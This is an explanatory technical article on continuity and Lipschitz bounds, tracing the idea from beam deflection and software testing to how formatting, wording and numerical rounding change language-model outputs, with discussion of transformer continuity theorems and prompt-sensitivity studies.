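# Continuity of response and input sensitivity in large language models

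## Why engineers rely on small changes having small effects

Continuity of response means that a small change in a system's input produces only a small change in its output. One of the first formulas structural engineers learn has this property. A simply supported beam rests on a support at each end, and a load at its middle pushes the middle down by PL³/48EI. LBCC's *Deflection in Simple Beams*, a chapter of a college textbook, defines P as the load, L as the length of the beam, E as the stiffness of the material (Young's modulus) and I as the second moment of area, which depends on the shape of the cross-section. The deflection is proportional to P, so 1% more load gives 1% more deflection.

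A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also turns an input into an output, but both are text. The model can change its answer when a user reformats a question, reorders its parts or replaces a word with a synonym. This is a nuisance in a chat, but it matters more to someone who has tested a model on a few thousand questions and wants to know how it will behave on the rest, because continuity is the basis for predicting untested cases from tested ones with the beam.

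The formula predicts that a steel beam 6 metres long, with E at 200 gigapascals and I at 50 million mm⁴, bends by 4.5 mm under a load of 10 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of a tonne, and by 4.545 mm under 10.1 kN. According to LBCC, a floor that sinks by more than 1/360 of its span under the people and furniture on it will typically feel bouncy or crack the plaster. For this beam, that limit is 16.7 mm. Each extra kilonewton adds 0.45 mm, so the beam reaches the limit at about 37 kN. An engineer who has checked the beam at 10 kN has no reason to check it again at 11, 12 and 13. The formula assumes a slender beam, an elastic material and small deflections. Some structures respond abruptly outside such conditions, as a slender column does when it buckles.

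### Distance, continuity and the Lipschitz constant

Calling a change small requires a way to measure the distance between two inputs. A distance is a number that is zero when the inputs are identical and grows as they become more different. Mathematicians usually also require that the distance from x to y equal the distance from y to x, and that going through a third point never be shorter than going directly. For two loads, the distance is the difference in kilonewtons. For two lists of numbers of equal length, it can be the largest difference between items in the same position. For two pieces of text, a common choice is the edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

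A function is continuous at an input if its output stays as close as one likes to the original output, provided the input changes little enough. The exact version uses two small positive numbers, ε for the output and δ for the input. Writing d for distance, f is continuous at x if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that d(x, x′) < δ implies d(f(x), f(x′)) < ε.

The response is continuous if, for every tolerance on the deflection, however strict, the engineer can find a tolerance on the load that guarantees it. For the beam above, a load tolerance of 0.22 kN guarantees a deflection tolerance of 0.1 mm.

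The definition doesn't limit how small δ may have to be, so it doesn't limit how much a function can amplify a small change in its input. The exponential function eˣ is continuous everywhere, yet moving x from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01, while moving x from 20 to 20.01 changes it by about 4.9 million. An engineer who knows only that a response is continuous can rule out jumps, but can still be badly wrong about how much a small change in input will change the output.

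The Lipschitz constant supplies the missing limit. It is the smallest number L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input:

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair of inputs x and y.

The beam's constant L, for changes of load, is 0.45 mm per kN. (Engineers also use L for the length of a beam, which is unrelated.) A function that has such a constant is Lipschitz continuous, and δ = ε/L meets the challenge above. The exponential function has no Lipschitz constant over the whole number line, because its slope grows without bound, but between 0 and 1 it has one of about 2.72. Most useful Lipschitz constants are local, meaning that they hold only in a stated region.

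The margin connects these definitions with safety. It is the distance between the current output and the point at which a decision changes or the output passes a limit. The beam under 10 kN has a margin of 12.2 mm before the floor becomes bouncy.

### From a few tests to the whole range

Suppose that a steel bracket will carry any load from 0 to 400 kN, and that the stress in it, in megapascals (MPa), must never pass a fixed limit. An engineer can test a handful of loads. Let t be one of them, and suppose the test leaves a margin of at least m, so that the stress at t is no more than the limit minus m. For any other load x, the Lipschitz constant gives

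stress at x ≤ stress at t + L · |x − t| ≤ limit − m + L · |x − t|.

The right-hand side stays at or below the limit as long as |x − t| is no more than m/L, so one test covers every load within m/L of the tested load. Neighbouring tests leave no gap if their loads are at most 2m/L apart.

If the stress changes by at most L = 2 MPa per kN and every test leaves a margin of at least 40 MPa, each test covers loads up to 20 kN on either side. An engineer can therefore divide the range from 0 to 400 kN into ten intervals of 40 kN and test the midpoint of each (20, 60, 100 and so on up to 380 kN). These ten tests show that the stress stays within its limit at every load in the range, including loads that nobody applied. A test that leaves a margin of 100 MPa covers 50 kN on either side, so the engineer can space the tests more widely there. Halving the margin or doubling L doubles the number of tests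 needed.

Engineers cannot determine L from the ten tests alone. If the stress is 100 MPa at 60 kN and 150 MPa at 100 kN, the average slope between the two is 1.25 MPa per kN, which shows only that L is at least 1.25. There could be a narrow spike in stress at 80 kN without any change in either reading. Engineers rule out such a spike using a theory of how steel deforms or long experience with brackets of the same kind.

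US aviation law makes a similar distinction. Under eCFR's *§ 29.307 Proof of structure*, which covers helicopters and other rotorcraft, the manufacturer has to show strength "for each critical loading condition". These conditions form a finite list, although loads in flight vary continuously. The manufacturer may rely on structural analysis only if experience has shown that method to be reliable for structures of the same kind. Otherwise it has to run load tests.

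Researchers in other fields state this assumption explicitly. *Controllability Test for Nonlinear Datatic Systems* (2024) covers control systems that engineers know only from recorded pairs of states, each pair giving a state and the one that followed it a step later. The method assumes a Lipschitz constant for the system so that each recorded point can represent its whole neighbourhood. Without that assumption, the data would describe only isolated points. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. If L is the Lipschitz constant of a region of radius r around x, a single computed output f(x) is enough to show that every output in that region lies between f(x) − L·r and f(x) + L·r.

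The method requires many tests when a system has many inputs. If a bracket takes d independent loads and each needs ten levels, the engineer has to test all 10^d combinations. Ten levels per load are enough if 2 MPa per kN limits the effect of changing all the loads together. But if each load can separately change the stress by 2 MPa per kN, the effects may add up, so each load is allowed only 1/d of the margin and needs 10·d levels.

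| Number of independent loads | Tests, if one limit holds for all loads moving together | Tests, if the effects of the loads can add up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 27,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | about 47 billion |

With six loads, continuity still bounds the response in every untested case, but it requires more tests than any laboratory will run. Engineers can manage with fewer because they know more than L. They may know that the response is linear, that the loads act independently, or which few combinations are the worst.

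### Is software continuous?

A computer program has no material that stretches slightly more under slightly more load. In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the US government on the computing for a planned defence against nuclear missiles. He submitted eight short essays with his resignation on why nobody would be able to trust the software. Parnas (1985) published them in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, and the first essay starts from continuity.

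Parnas classifies engineering products by their states as analog, discrete or hybrid. Analog systems, the core of traditional engineering, have infinitely many stable states within a broad operating range, and continuous functions describe them. He writes that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises", provided that its designers keep every component within its normal range and test that they have done so. Discrete systems, built from parts with a finite number of states, lack this guarantee, but before digital computers they were small enough to test in every state. Engineers can analyze hybrid systems, such as a circuit with a few diodes, by listing the few discrete states and using continuous mathematics within each.

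Parnas argues that software fits none of these methods. It has far too many states to test one by one. Computer hardware also has very many states, but its makers assemble it from copies of small circuits that they can test exhaustively, and programs seldom have that repetitive structure. The functions that describe software are not continuous, so the engineer's usual mathematics does not help either. Parnas calls this "a fundamental difference that will not disappear with improved technology". He discusses two remedies, building programs from small, well-organised modules and replacing continuous mathematics with logic. He considered both worthwhile but neither close to sufficient for real systems.

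De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had already listed "the absence of continuity" among the reasons why formal proofs about real programs are hard to justify and manage. In 2002, Hamlet examined how this lack of continuity affects testing. Jackson (2009) concluded in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* that because software is not continuous, a successful test "says nothing about the system's response to a similar but distinct input".

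Jackson also considers a way of testing that does not rely on continuity. Developers can draw test cases at random, in the proportions in which users will produce them, and use the results to make a claim about how often the system fails. To claim with 99% confidence that it fails on no more than one input in a thousand, they need about 5,000 tests without a failure. If they find ten bugs, they need closer to 20,000 further tests without a failure. Unlike the figures for the bracket, these do not grow with the number of inputs. But the claim is weaker, because it covers the failure rate and not each input, and Jackson warns that it rests on "some dubious statistical assumptions".

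Taken literally, the statement that software is not continuous is false for the many programs that work on whole numbers or text, where the smallest possible change has a definite size. If inputs are whole numbers, δ = ½ always satisfies the ε–δ definition of continuity, because the only input within that distance of x is x itself. This kind of continuity is of no practical use. Demillo and Lipton (1991), in *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, proved a less trivial result. For any software system that can be described as a step-by-step change of discrete states, there is a smooth function on the real numbers that agrees with it on every legal state and has the same complexity. They suggested that the methods of classical analysis could therefore, in principle, be applied to software.

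The result is sound, but by itself it doesn't help a tester much, because a smooth curve can be arbitrarily steep. For a door lock that opens only for badge number 4711, a smooth curve through all the outputs is flat at zero except for one sharp peak. Under the test-spacing rule, one test covers a radius of m/L. Because the outputs for neighbouring badge numbers can differ by the full range, from 0 to 1, that radius contains only the badge number tested, so the only complete test is to try every badge. This restates Jackson's claim in engineering terms and shifts the dispute from whether software is continuous to how large L is for a given program and who can establish it.

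The computer scientists Swarat Chaudhuri, Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman showed that L is small for many everyday programs and that a largely automatic procedure can prove it. Sorting is their plainest example. Standard sorting programs repeatedly compare two numbers and choose the next step based on the result, so a tiny change in a number can send the program down a different path. Yet sorting is 1-Lipschitz (L = 1), meaning that if no item in the list changes by more than ε, the value at each position in the sorted list changes by at most ε. Take the k smallest items of the old list. Each has grown by at most ε, so at least k items in the new list lie at or below the old k-th value plus ε, and the new k-th value cannot be higher than that. The same argument in reverse shows that it cannot be more than ε lower than the old one. For example, the list 3.0, 1.0, 2.9 becomes 1.0, 2.9,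 3.0 when sorted. If the list changes to 2.9, 1.1, 3.0, the program takes a different path through its comparisons, but the result is 1.1, 2.9, 3.0.

A program that finds the shortest route through a road network outputs a route and its length, but only the length is stable under small changes in the lengths of the roads. If the network has N roads and the length of each changes by at most ε, the length of the shortest route changes by at most N·ε, since the old shortest route grows by no more than that. The route itself has no Lipschitz constant. If one route is 10.0 km long and another, over different roads, is 10.1 km, roadworks that add 0.2 km to the first raise the shortest length by only 0.1 km but send the driver along entirely different roads.

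Whether a small change has a small effect can also depend on which input changes. In the knapsack problem, a program picks the most valuable set of items that fits a budget. Changing every item's value a little changes the best total only a little, but if an item's price rises by a cent and the item no longer fits the budget, the best total can fall sharply.

The proof method follows the structure of the program. For a branch, it checks that both alternatives are continuous and that they give the same result at inputs where a tiny change could flip the choice. A program that computes the absolute value of a number passes because it returns x or −x depending on the sign, and the two agree at zero. For a loop, it checks that one pass is continuous and that a tiny change in the input cannot make the loop stop so much earlier or later that the results diverge. The paper acknowledges that complete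 software systems are rarely continuous and proposes the method for modules inside them.

*Technical Perspective*, an introduction printed with their paper in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, adds a reason why ordinary testing works as well as it does. Somebody who has checked a square-root program at 10, 100 and 1,000 expects it to be right in between, though it could logically be wrong there. The expectation usually holds because programmers prefer abstractions that are easy to reason about, and so "naturally strive toward continuity". This is an observation made without measurements, and it concerns programs that people write by hand. An automatic training process sets the billions of numbers inside a language model, so programmers' habits are no reason to expect continuity there.

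*Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra, 2013) shows how to bound a program's error between tests without assuming that the program is continuous or knowing L. Engineers cannot interpolate between tests of an unknown program, because its behaviour might jump. But many programs in industrial devices are supposed to be monotonic, meaning that a higher input never gives a lower output. Suppose an engineer can prove from the code that a program is monotonic, and it gives correct outputs for two test inputs. For any input between those two, both the program's output and the correct value must lie between the tested outputs, so neither the error nor any jump can exceed the difference between them.

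The number of tests then depends only on the accuracy the engineer wants. To keep the error within a fraction r of the full output range, 1 + 1/r tests are enough if the inputs are chosen so that their correct outputs are evenly spaced. That means five tests for 25% and 101 for 1%. Evenly spaced inputs require more tests if the response is steep in places. Bishop and colleagues give 201 tests for 1% accuracy when the steepest slope is twice the average. Unless the function has some special structure, the number of tests grows rapidly with the number of inputs. If one input needs k tests, n inputs need roughly (n·k) to the power n, by the same reasoning as in the last column of the table above. But k tests are still enough if the function is a sum of the same one-input function applied to each input.

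They tried the method on a commercial alarm unit under assessment for nuclear power plants. The unit has about 12,000 lines of code, measures a quantity such as temperature or pressure, and raises an alarm when it passes a set limit. The code analysis took 15 days and the testing one day, and together they showed that the output stays within a 1% error band. The alarm is therefore certain to sound once the measured value exceeds the limit by more than 1% of the input range, and a plant operator can allow for this error by setting the limit slightly lower. One function of over 1,000 lines was too complex for a complete machine-checked proof with the resources available, so the team covered part of it by hand, along with the whole of another function. The guarantee depends on that manual work being correct.

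Jackson's sentence is therefore right as a default, but it has exceptions. A passed test is evidence about how a program will handle a similar input only once somebody has established a property of the program that connects the two inputs. For sorting or for an alarm unit, people have done this by reading the code.

With text, it is also harder to define "similar". Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* that distances between raw data are often the wrong ones to limit. For example, a program that looks up a user in a database by number returns at most one record for the input "3". If the program is carelessly written, the input "3 OR 1 = 1", which is nine characters longer, returns the whole table because the added condition is true of every record. A legitimate ten-digit number is just as far from 3 in edit distance and does no harm. The harmful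 input differs from the harmless one in its number of logical operators, so they propose measuring that instead. Their version of the Lipschitz condition requires that the distance between chosen properties of two outputs be at most k times the distance between chosen properties of the inputs. Two inputs that share the chosen property must therefore give outputs at distance zero.

This condition is close to what one would want from a language model, where two questions with the same meaning should get answers with the same meaning, however many characters differ. But it is harder to use than Lipschitz continuity, even for ordinary programs. When one Lipschitz function feeds another, the combination is also Lipschitz, with a constant no larger than the product of the two constants. Campion and colleagues show that their version needs extra conditions to combine in this way, because the property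 that one part of a program preserves may not be the one the next part depends on. The condition is also harder to apply to language than to code, because no known procedure for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is as exact as counting the logical operators in a line of code.

### Terms for language models and safety arguments

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, so a long or rare word may take up several. The prompt is the model's input text, which consists of the user's question and any instructions, examples or documents that come with it.

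The model uses the prompt to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula then turns these scores into the next-token distribution, which is the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. To produce an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. If one token has a probability of 0.41 and another 0.40, shifting 0.02 from the first to the second changes the choice. Similarly, a small change in the length of one road can change which route is shortest, even though the length of the shortest route barely changes.

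A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Jackson describes the similar dependability case, in which a developer states a system's critical properties and argues that the software, together with the equipment and people around it, secures them. He says an independent expert should be able to check the argument with much less effort than it took to build, and the developer should state every assumption the argument does not justify. When the evidence consists of tests, the argument needs a step from the tested inputs to the inputs the system will receive in use.

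## How a change to a prompt passes through a language model

Saying that a small change to a prompt had a large effect requires a way to measure both. Kilonewtons and millimetres are the obvious units for the load on a beam and how far it bends, but there are several reasonable ways to measure changes in prompts and answers, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by another.

### Distances between prompts and between answers

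In the sentence "The valve is shut", adding a second space between two words takes one single-character edit. Inserting "not" takes four, counting the space, and replacing "shut" with "closed" takes six. The sentence with the opposite meaning is therefore closer to the original in edit distance than the sentence with the same meaning.

Another measure of the difference between two prompts is the relative Hamming distance, the fraction of positions at which two token sequences of equal length differ. It works well for substitutions, but it is undefined when a user inserts a word, because the lengths then differ. If one cuts the longer prompt to the original length, nearly every position after the insertion may hold a different token.

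A change to a prompt can also be measured by the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its tokens. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so even opposites such as "open" and "shut" can be close together. Users mostly care whether the meaning stays the same, which is harder to measure than embedding distance.

The response needs a measure as well:

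| What one measures | Example of a change | Can it change by a small amount? |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | The score of "yes" falls from 2.00 to 1.97 | Yes |
| Next-token distribution | The probability of "yes" falls from 51% to 50% | Yes |
| Text | "Shut" becomes "closed", or "yes" becomes "no" | Not by less than one token |
| Correctness | A right answer becomes wrong | No, if the question has one right answer |
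| Action | A program that acts on the answer opens a valve | Yes if the valve can open by 1%, no if it is either open or shut |

An edit can have a large effect on one row and none on another. For example, if a model switches from "shut" to "closed", its text changes but its answer stays the same.

Adding "not" to a prompt should change a model's response substantially. A model that gave the same answer for "the valve is shut" and "the valve is not shut" would be stable but useless. Repeated negation is the extreme case, and *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) uses it as an example. The truth of a statement with nested negations depends on whether their number is even or odd, so adding or removing any one of them reverses it. Computer scientists call the function that determines whether the number is even or odd PARITY.

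A model's output should change little when a prompt edit preserves meaning and substantially when the edit alters the correct answer, so uniformly low sensitivity is the wrong goal. A Lipschitz constant for edit distance can't distinguish these two kinds of edit. If the constant is large enough to let four inserted characters reverse the answer, it also lets four stray spaces reverse it.

### From text to logits

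A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens. A misspelt word is rare, so "temperatrue" may take three or four tokens where "temperature" takes one. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so one added space can change several tokens. If the number of tokens changes, every token after the change moves to a new position.

The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. The table has finitely many rows, so changing a token to one with a different embedding changes the input by at least some minimum amount. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on real numbers, which also works on vectors that aren't in the table. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, used this to give existing models inputs that don't correspond to any token. They took points along the straight line from the embedding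 of "apples" to that of "bananas" and asked Meta's Llama 3 whether the thing at each point was red. Its answer changed smoothly from yes to no. When asked for the thing's most common colour, the model answered "green" along part of the line.

They also gave tokens a "duration", a factor that scales how much a token counts. As they shortened the four "apple" tokens in a sentence and asked how many fruits it mentioned, the model's preferred answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. Over 200 such counting tasks, the models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than they would have if duration made no difference.

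These experiments are good evidence that the function inside a model is continuous. They don't show that a small edit to a prompt will have a small effect, because a user can only switch from one row of the embedding table to another. The output may change smoothly along the line from "apples" to "bananas" and still end up far from where it began.

After the lookup, the embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer starts with attention, which mixes information between positions by taking a weighted average. For a given position, the model computes a score aₛ for every position s that it may use, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

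weight of s = exp(aₛ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(aₙ)).

An attention head averages the numbers held at each token's position, using weights computed from the tokens' scores. If 100 tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 1%, and changing one token's numbers moves the average by 1% of that change. If one token's score is 5 higher than the others, its weight is about 60%, and the same change to its numbers moves the average about 60 times as far. An edit to the prompt can also change the scores, which shifts weight among unedited tokens.

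A small network at each position processes the output of attention and passes the result to the next layer. In a decoder-only model, the design behind most chatbots, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so an edit can change the numbers only at its own position and later ones. The model computes the logits for the next token from the numbers at the last position.

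Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tracked how far apart two equivalent prompts drift on the way. Write h for the numbers inside the model at some layer (its hidden state), Δh for the difference between the two prompts there, and p for the probability of the correct next token. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent, gives approximately

|change in log p| ≤ ‖gradient of log p‖ · ‖Δh‖,

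where the bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. The gradient's length plays the part of a local Lipschitz constant. They put multiple-choice questions into 12 equivalent templates and ran them through 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In a Llama model with 3 billion, ‖Δh‖ grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose.

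For comparison, Liu and Chu examined an image classification network and found that pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of its stages. They conclude that language models disperse equivalent prompts instead of grouping them, and that this explains prompt sensitivity.

The explanation is plausible, but the bound is weak evidence for it. A high bound allows a large change in output but doesn't show that one occurs. The tangent also approximates the curve well only when Δh is small, so at a distance of 70 the neglected terms may matter and the inequality isn't guaranteed to hold. The comparison with images is also imperfect. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1, so distances between them can't exceed 2, and the language model's vectors can't have been scaled in the same way. Some of the growth may be due only to vectors getting longer in later layers. Two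 other results support the explanation. Within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, and forcing Δh to zero at a chosen layer made the models less sensitive.

In their comparison of edits to a set of open-ended instructions, typing errors moved the hidden state of a 4-billion-parameter model furthest, followed by stray spaces, punctuation and capitals, and then by paraphrases. This fits the account of tokenization above, since a typing error breaks a familiar word into unusual pieces, while a paraphrase of a few words leaves most tokens unchanged. In nearly all the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the logit than the question did.

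### From logits to text

The model turns logits into probabilities with the same formula that attention uses for its weights. Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance, with logits of 2.00 and 1.95. Their probabilities are 51.2% and 48.8%. If an edit to the prompt raises the second logit by 0.06, to 2.01, the probabilities become 49.75% and 50.25%, so each shifts by 1.5 points.

That is a small change. With two tokens, a probability never moves by more than a quarter of the change in a logit, so this step has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4. But under greedy decoding, the edit reverses the choice of token. This choice, like the choice of the shortest route, has no Lipschitz constant, but it does have a margin, which is the gap of 0.05 between the two logits. If an edit can move each logit by up to 0.03 in either direction, the first choice is guaranteed to stay the same only when the gap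 is more than 0.06.

Many chatbots pick the next token at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. With random sampling, the edit changes the chosen token in about 1.5% of draws, and a thousand users receive nearly the same mix of answers as before. Whether the model responds continuously therefore depends on whether we consider the distribution or a single text.

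Once the original and edited prompts have led to different tokens, the two texts the model is continuing differ in their most recent token, which usually has a strong effect on the next one. If the choice was between "shut" and "closed", the two answers may still end up with the same meaning, but after a "yes" or "no" the model will probably go on to justify whichever word it has written. A 300-token answer involves 300 such choices, and if two tokens are almost equally likely at even one of them, the edit can change the rest of the answer.

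### Different outputs from the same prompt

The numbers a model computes can differ even when the prompt stays the same, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. Near 1, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half of 1/128, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again.

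Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add them in parallel. The order of addition depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch, the group of requests they handle together. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people's requests arrive at the same time. As in the example above, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how rounding reverses the order of two nearly equally likely tokens, after which the rest of the text can diverge.

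Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. They show the probabilities at one point where two runs with the same prompt produced different text. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

The effect was largest in models that write long reasoning before they answer. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was tested on AIME'24, an exam of only 30 mathematics problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, it was zero on the exam and 0.12 points on the larger set.

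In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested whether such reversals come from near-ties. They compared the choices a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, made when it processed each text alone with those it made when it processed the texts in a batch of 32. The model used a 16-bit format that rounds more finely than bfloat16. Of 32,640 choices, 62 reversed, and in all 62 the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all choices had gaps that small. No choices changed when they processed the same texts alone a second time, so batching caused the reversals.

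Reversals were more frequent in bfloat16, occurring in 320 of 32,640 choices (about 1%) in another run. If they occurred independently at that rate, a 100-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. The rates also depend on details that few people would think to report, such as text length. In bfloat16, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but it did affect texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16.

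In the terms of the first section, two identical prompts, at distance zero, can give outputs that are far apart. The output of a model running on such a system depends on the state of the machines as well as on the prompt, so measuring the effect of an edit requires knowing how much the output changes without one. Engineers can remove this source of variation by fixing the order of the sums, or largely remove it by computing with 32-bit numbers, but the model then runs more slowly or uses more memory. The near-ties remain, however, and an edit to the prompt can still change their outcome.

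### Continuity theorems for transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built from the attention layers described above. Because attention averages over many positions, one token in a long prompt should seemingly have little influence. Hahn proved a version of this for encoders, in which every position can use the whole input. Replacing one symbol other than the last in an input of n symbols changes the numbers at the final position by at most a constant divided by n.

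The proof relies on the attention scores having a limit. If every score lies between −A and A, no token can have a weight of more than

exp(A) / (exp(A) + (n − 1) · exp(−A)),

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The shrinking can start very late. If A is 5, one token can still hold half the weight in an input of 22,000 tokens. The constant also grows with the number of layers and the size of the parameters, and Hahn cautions that the result need not limit practical systems.

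Hahn and Rofin (2024) point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that the 1/n limit would make it difficult to learn a function as simple as "report the first symbol", which transformers learn easily. Real transformers include layer normalisation, which divides the numbers at each position by their own spread. When the spread is small, the division magnifies small differences, so the limit no longer holds in that form.

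Chatbots mostly use decoders, to which Hahn's proof does not carry over directly. The first few positions of a decoder have very little to average over, so changing the first token can alter them a great deal, and later positions draw on them. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, showed how to control this effect. Their theorem has the ε–δ form. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for any two prompts of the same length with the same last token,

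if they differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, no next-token probability differs by more than ε.

The same δ works for prompts of every length and content. The proof allows a small fraction of positions to change by any amount, and shows that after each layer this fraction is still small and the numbers at the last position have changed only slightly. The last token must stay the same because the numbers at its position feed directly into the prediction.

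The theorem also requires "compact positional encoding", meaning that the numbers the model uses to mark positions stay within fixed bounds however long the prompt gets. Pasten and colleagues say that this covers the widely used rotary method. The theorem does not cover designs that sharpen attention as prompts grow longer, which can preserve the influence of a single token. The score gap a token needs grows with the length of the prompt. To hold 60% of the attention weight, it needs a score about 5.0 above the rest among 100 tokens and about 7.3 above the rest among 1,000. Layer normalisation is allowed as long as the model adds a small constant to the spread before dividing by it, which is standard practice.

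They tested the prediction by asking models to continue prompts with 190 zeros. They changed randomly chosen zeros other than the last and counted how often the next token changed in 100 trials. With one zero changed, the next token stayed the same in every trial for every model. With nine changed (about 5%), it still stayed the same in every trial for nearly all models. Changes near the end of the sequence had the most effect and changes near the start almost none. The results agree with the theorem, but the test is easy. After 189 zeros and a single 1, zero is still the sensible continuation, and the model prefers it by a large margin. The results are weak evidence about prompts on which two answers are nearly tied.

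The theorem may guarantee nothing for short prompts. It proves that δ exists but does not compute it for any model. The smallest possible change to a 20-token prompt is one token, or 5%. If δ for the desired ε is 1%, the theorem covers a one-token change only in prompts of at least 100 tokens. If δ is 0.01%, the prompt must have at least 10,000 tokens. For anything shorter, the only prompt within δ is the prompt itself. Whatever the prompt's length, the theorem does not cover inserting "not" or adding a space that creates an extra token, because the two prompts then have different numbers of tokens.

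Where the theorem applies, it covers important edits as well as harmless ones. A decoder that confidently continues a long run of zeros must also predict zero in any sequence where ones are rare enough, even if the ones follow a regular pattern. Pasten and colleagues deduce that no model of this kind can learn every repeating pattern. In their tests, Llama 2 could continue such patterns only up to a certain period, and this limit rose as they showed it more repetitions.

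A more practical test used 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with a syntax error. The two versions differed in a single token, such as "for" in place of "=", and the models had to say whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B changed its answer in 21% of the pairs, and Microsoft's phi-4 in none. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, did much better but still failed on at least 20%. Continuity may explain these failures, or the models may have failed to detect the error. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows δ for these models. The results do show that, by 2025, a one-token edit could change a model's response too little as well as too much.

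### A bias towards low average sensitivity

Hahn and Rofin studied which functions transformers tend to learn, as opposed to which they can represent. Their functions take a string of n bits and return yes or no. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would each reverse the answer if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings. A function that reports the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. PARITY, which reports whether the number of ones is odd, has the highest possible average sensitivity, n, because every flip reverses the answer. The average sensitivity of MAJORITY, which reports whether most of the bits are ones, lies in between and grows roughly with the square root of n.

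They proved that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, tiny random changes to its parameters alter its outputs considerably. Training adjusts parameters in small steps and tends to end at values where small changes do little harm, so it rarely produces such functions. In experiments that support this, they trained transformers on part of the 1,024 possible strings of ten bits, labelled by a random function, and had them predict the remaining labels. The learned functions had a lower average sensitivity than the random functions that supplied the labels.

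Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If a model goes through a string one bit at a time and writes down after each bit whether the number of ones so far is even, each step depends only on the previous result and the new bit. In a test with strings of up to about 300 bits, the fragility stayed low. This may be part of why models that reason in writing cope better with small edits that matter. However, they also produce more tokens, which creates more chances for a near-tie between possible next tokens to go the other way.

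A bias towards low sensitivity is compatible with models changing their answers when a user adds a space. One reason is that the theorem is about encoders with a single output and very long inputs, and Hahn and Rofin leave the question open for decoders. Another is that a function with low average sensitivity can still be very sensitive at inputs close to its decision threshold. For example, MAJORITY on 11 bits has an average sensitivity of 2.7. When exactly six bits are ones, flipping any of those six reverses the answer, but no single flip can when seven or more are ones. Averaging over random bit strings doesn't show how many of the prompts people actually write are close to a threshold.

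## Measured effects of formatting, wording and order

No theorem gives the number of everyday prompts that lie close to a decision threshold, so researchers estimate it by experiment. They give a model several equivalent versions of the same questions and compare its scores, usually its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The spread is the difference between the best and worst accuracy across the versions, in percentage points.

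### Equivalent formats

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts. Their method, FormatSpread, treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A hand-written grammar lists the alternatives for each part. The label can be in capitals or lower case, the separator can be a colon, a double colon or a line break, and list items can be numbered (A), (B) or [I], [II]. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same labels in the same structure, so the wording stays the same while punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering change.

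Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers per task. FormatSpread estimates the spread from 40,000 by using earlier results to choose which format to test next. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. It draws one random value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a few more questions, updates that format's distribution and repeats. Promising formats therefore get most of the tests, but the others are still tested occasionally. Half the budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst.

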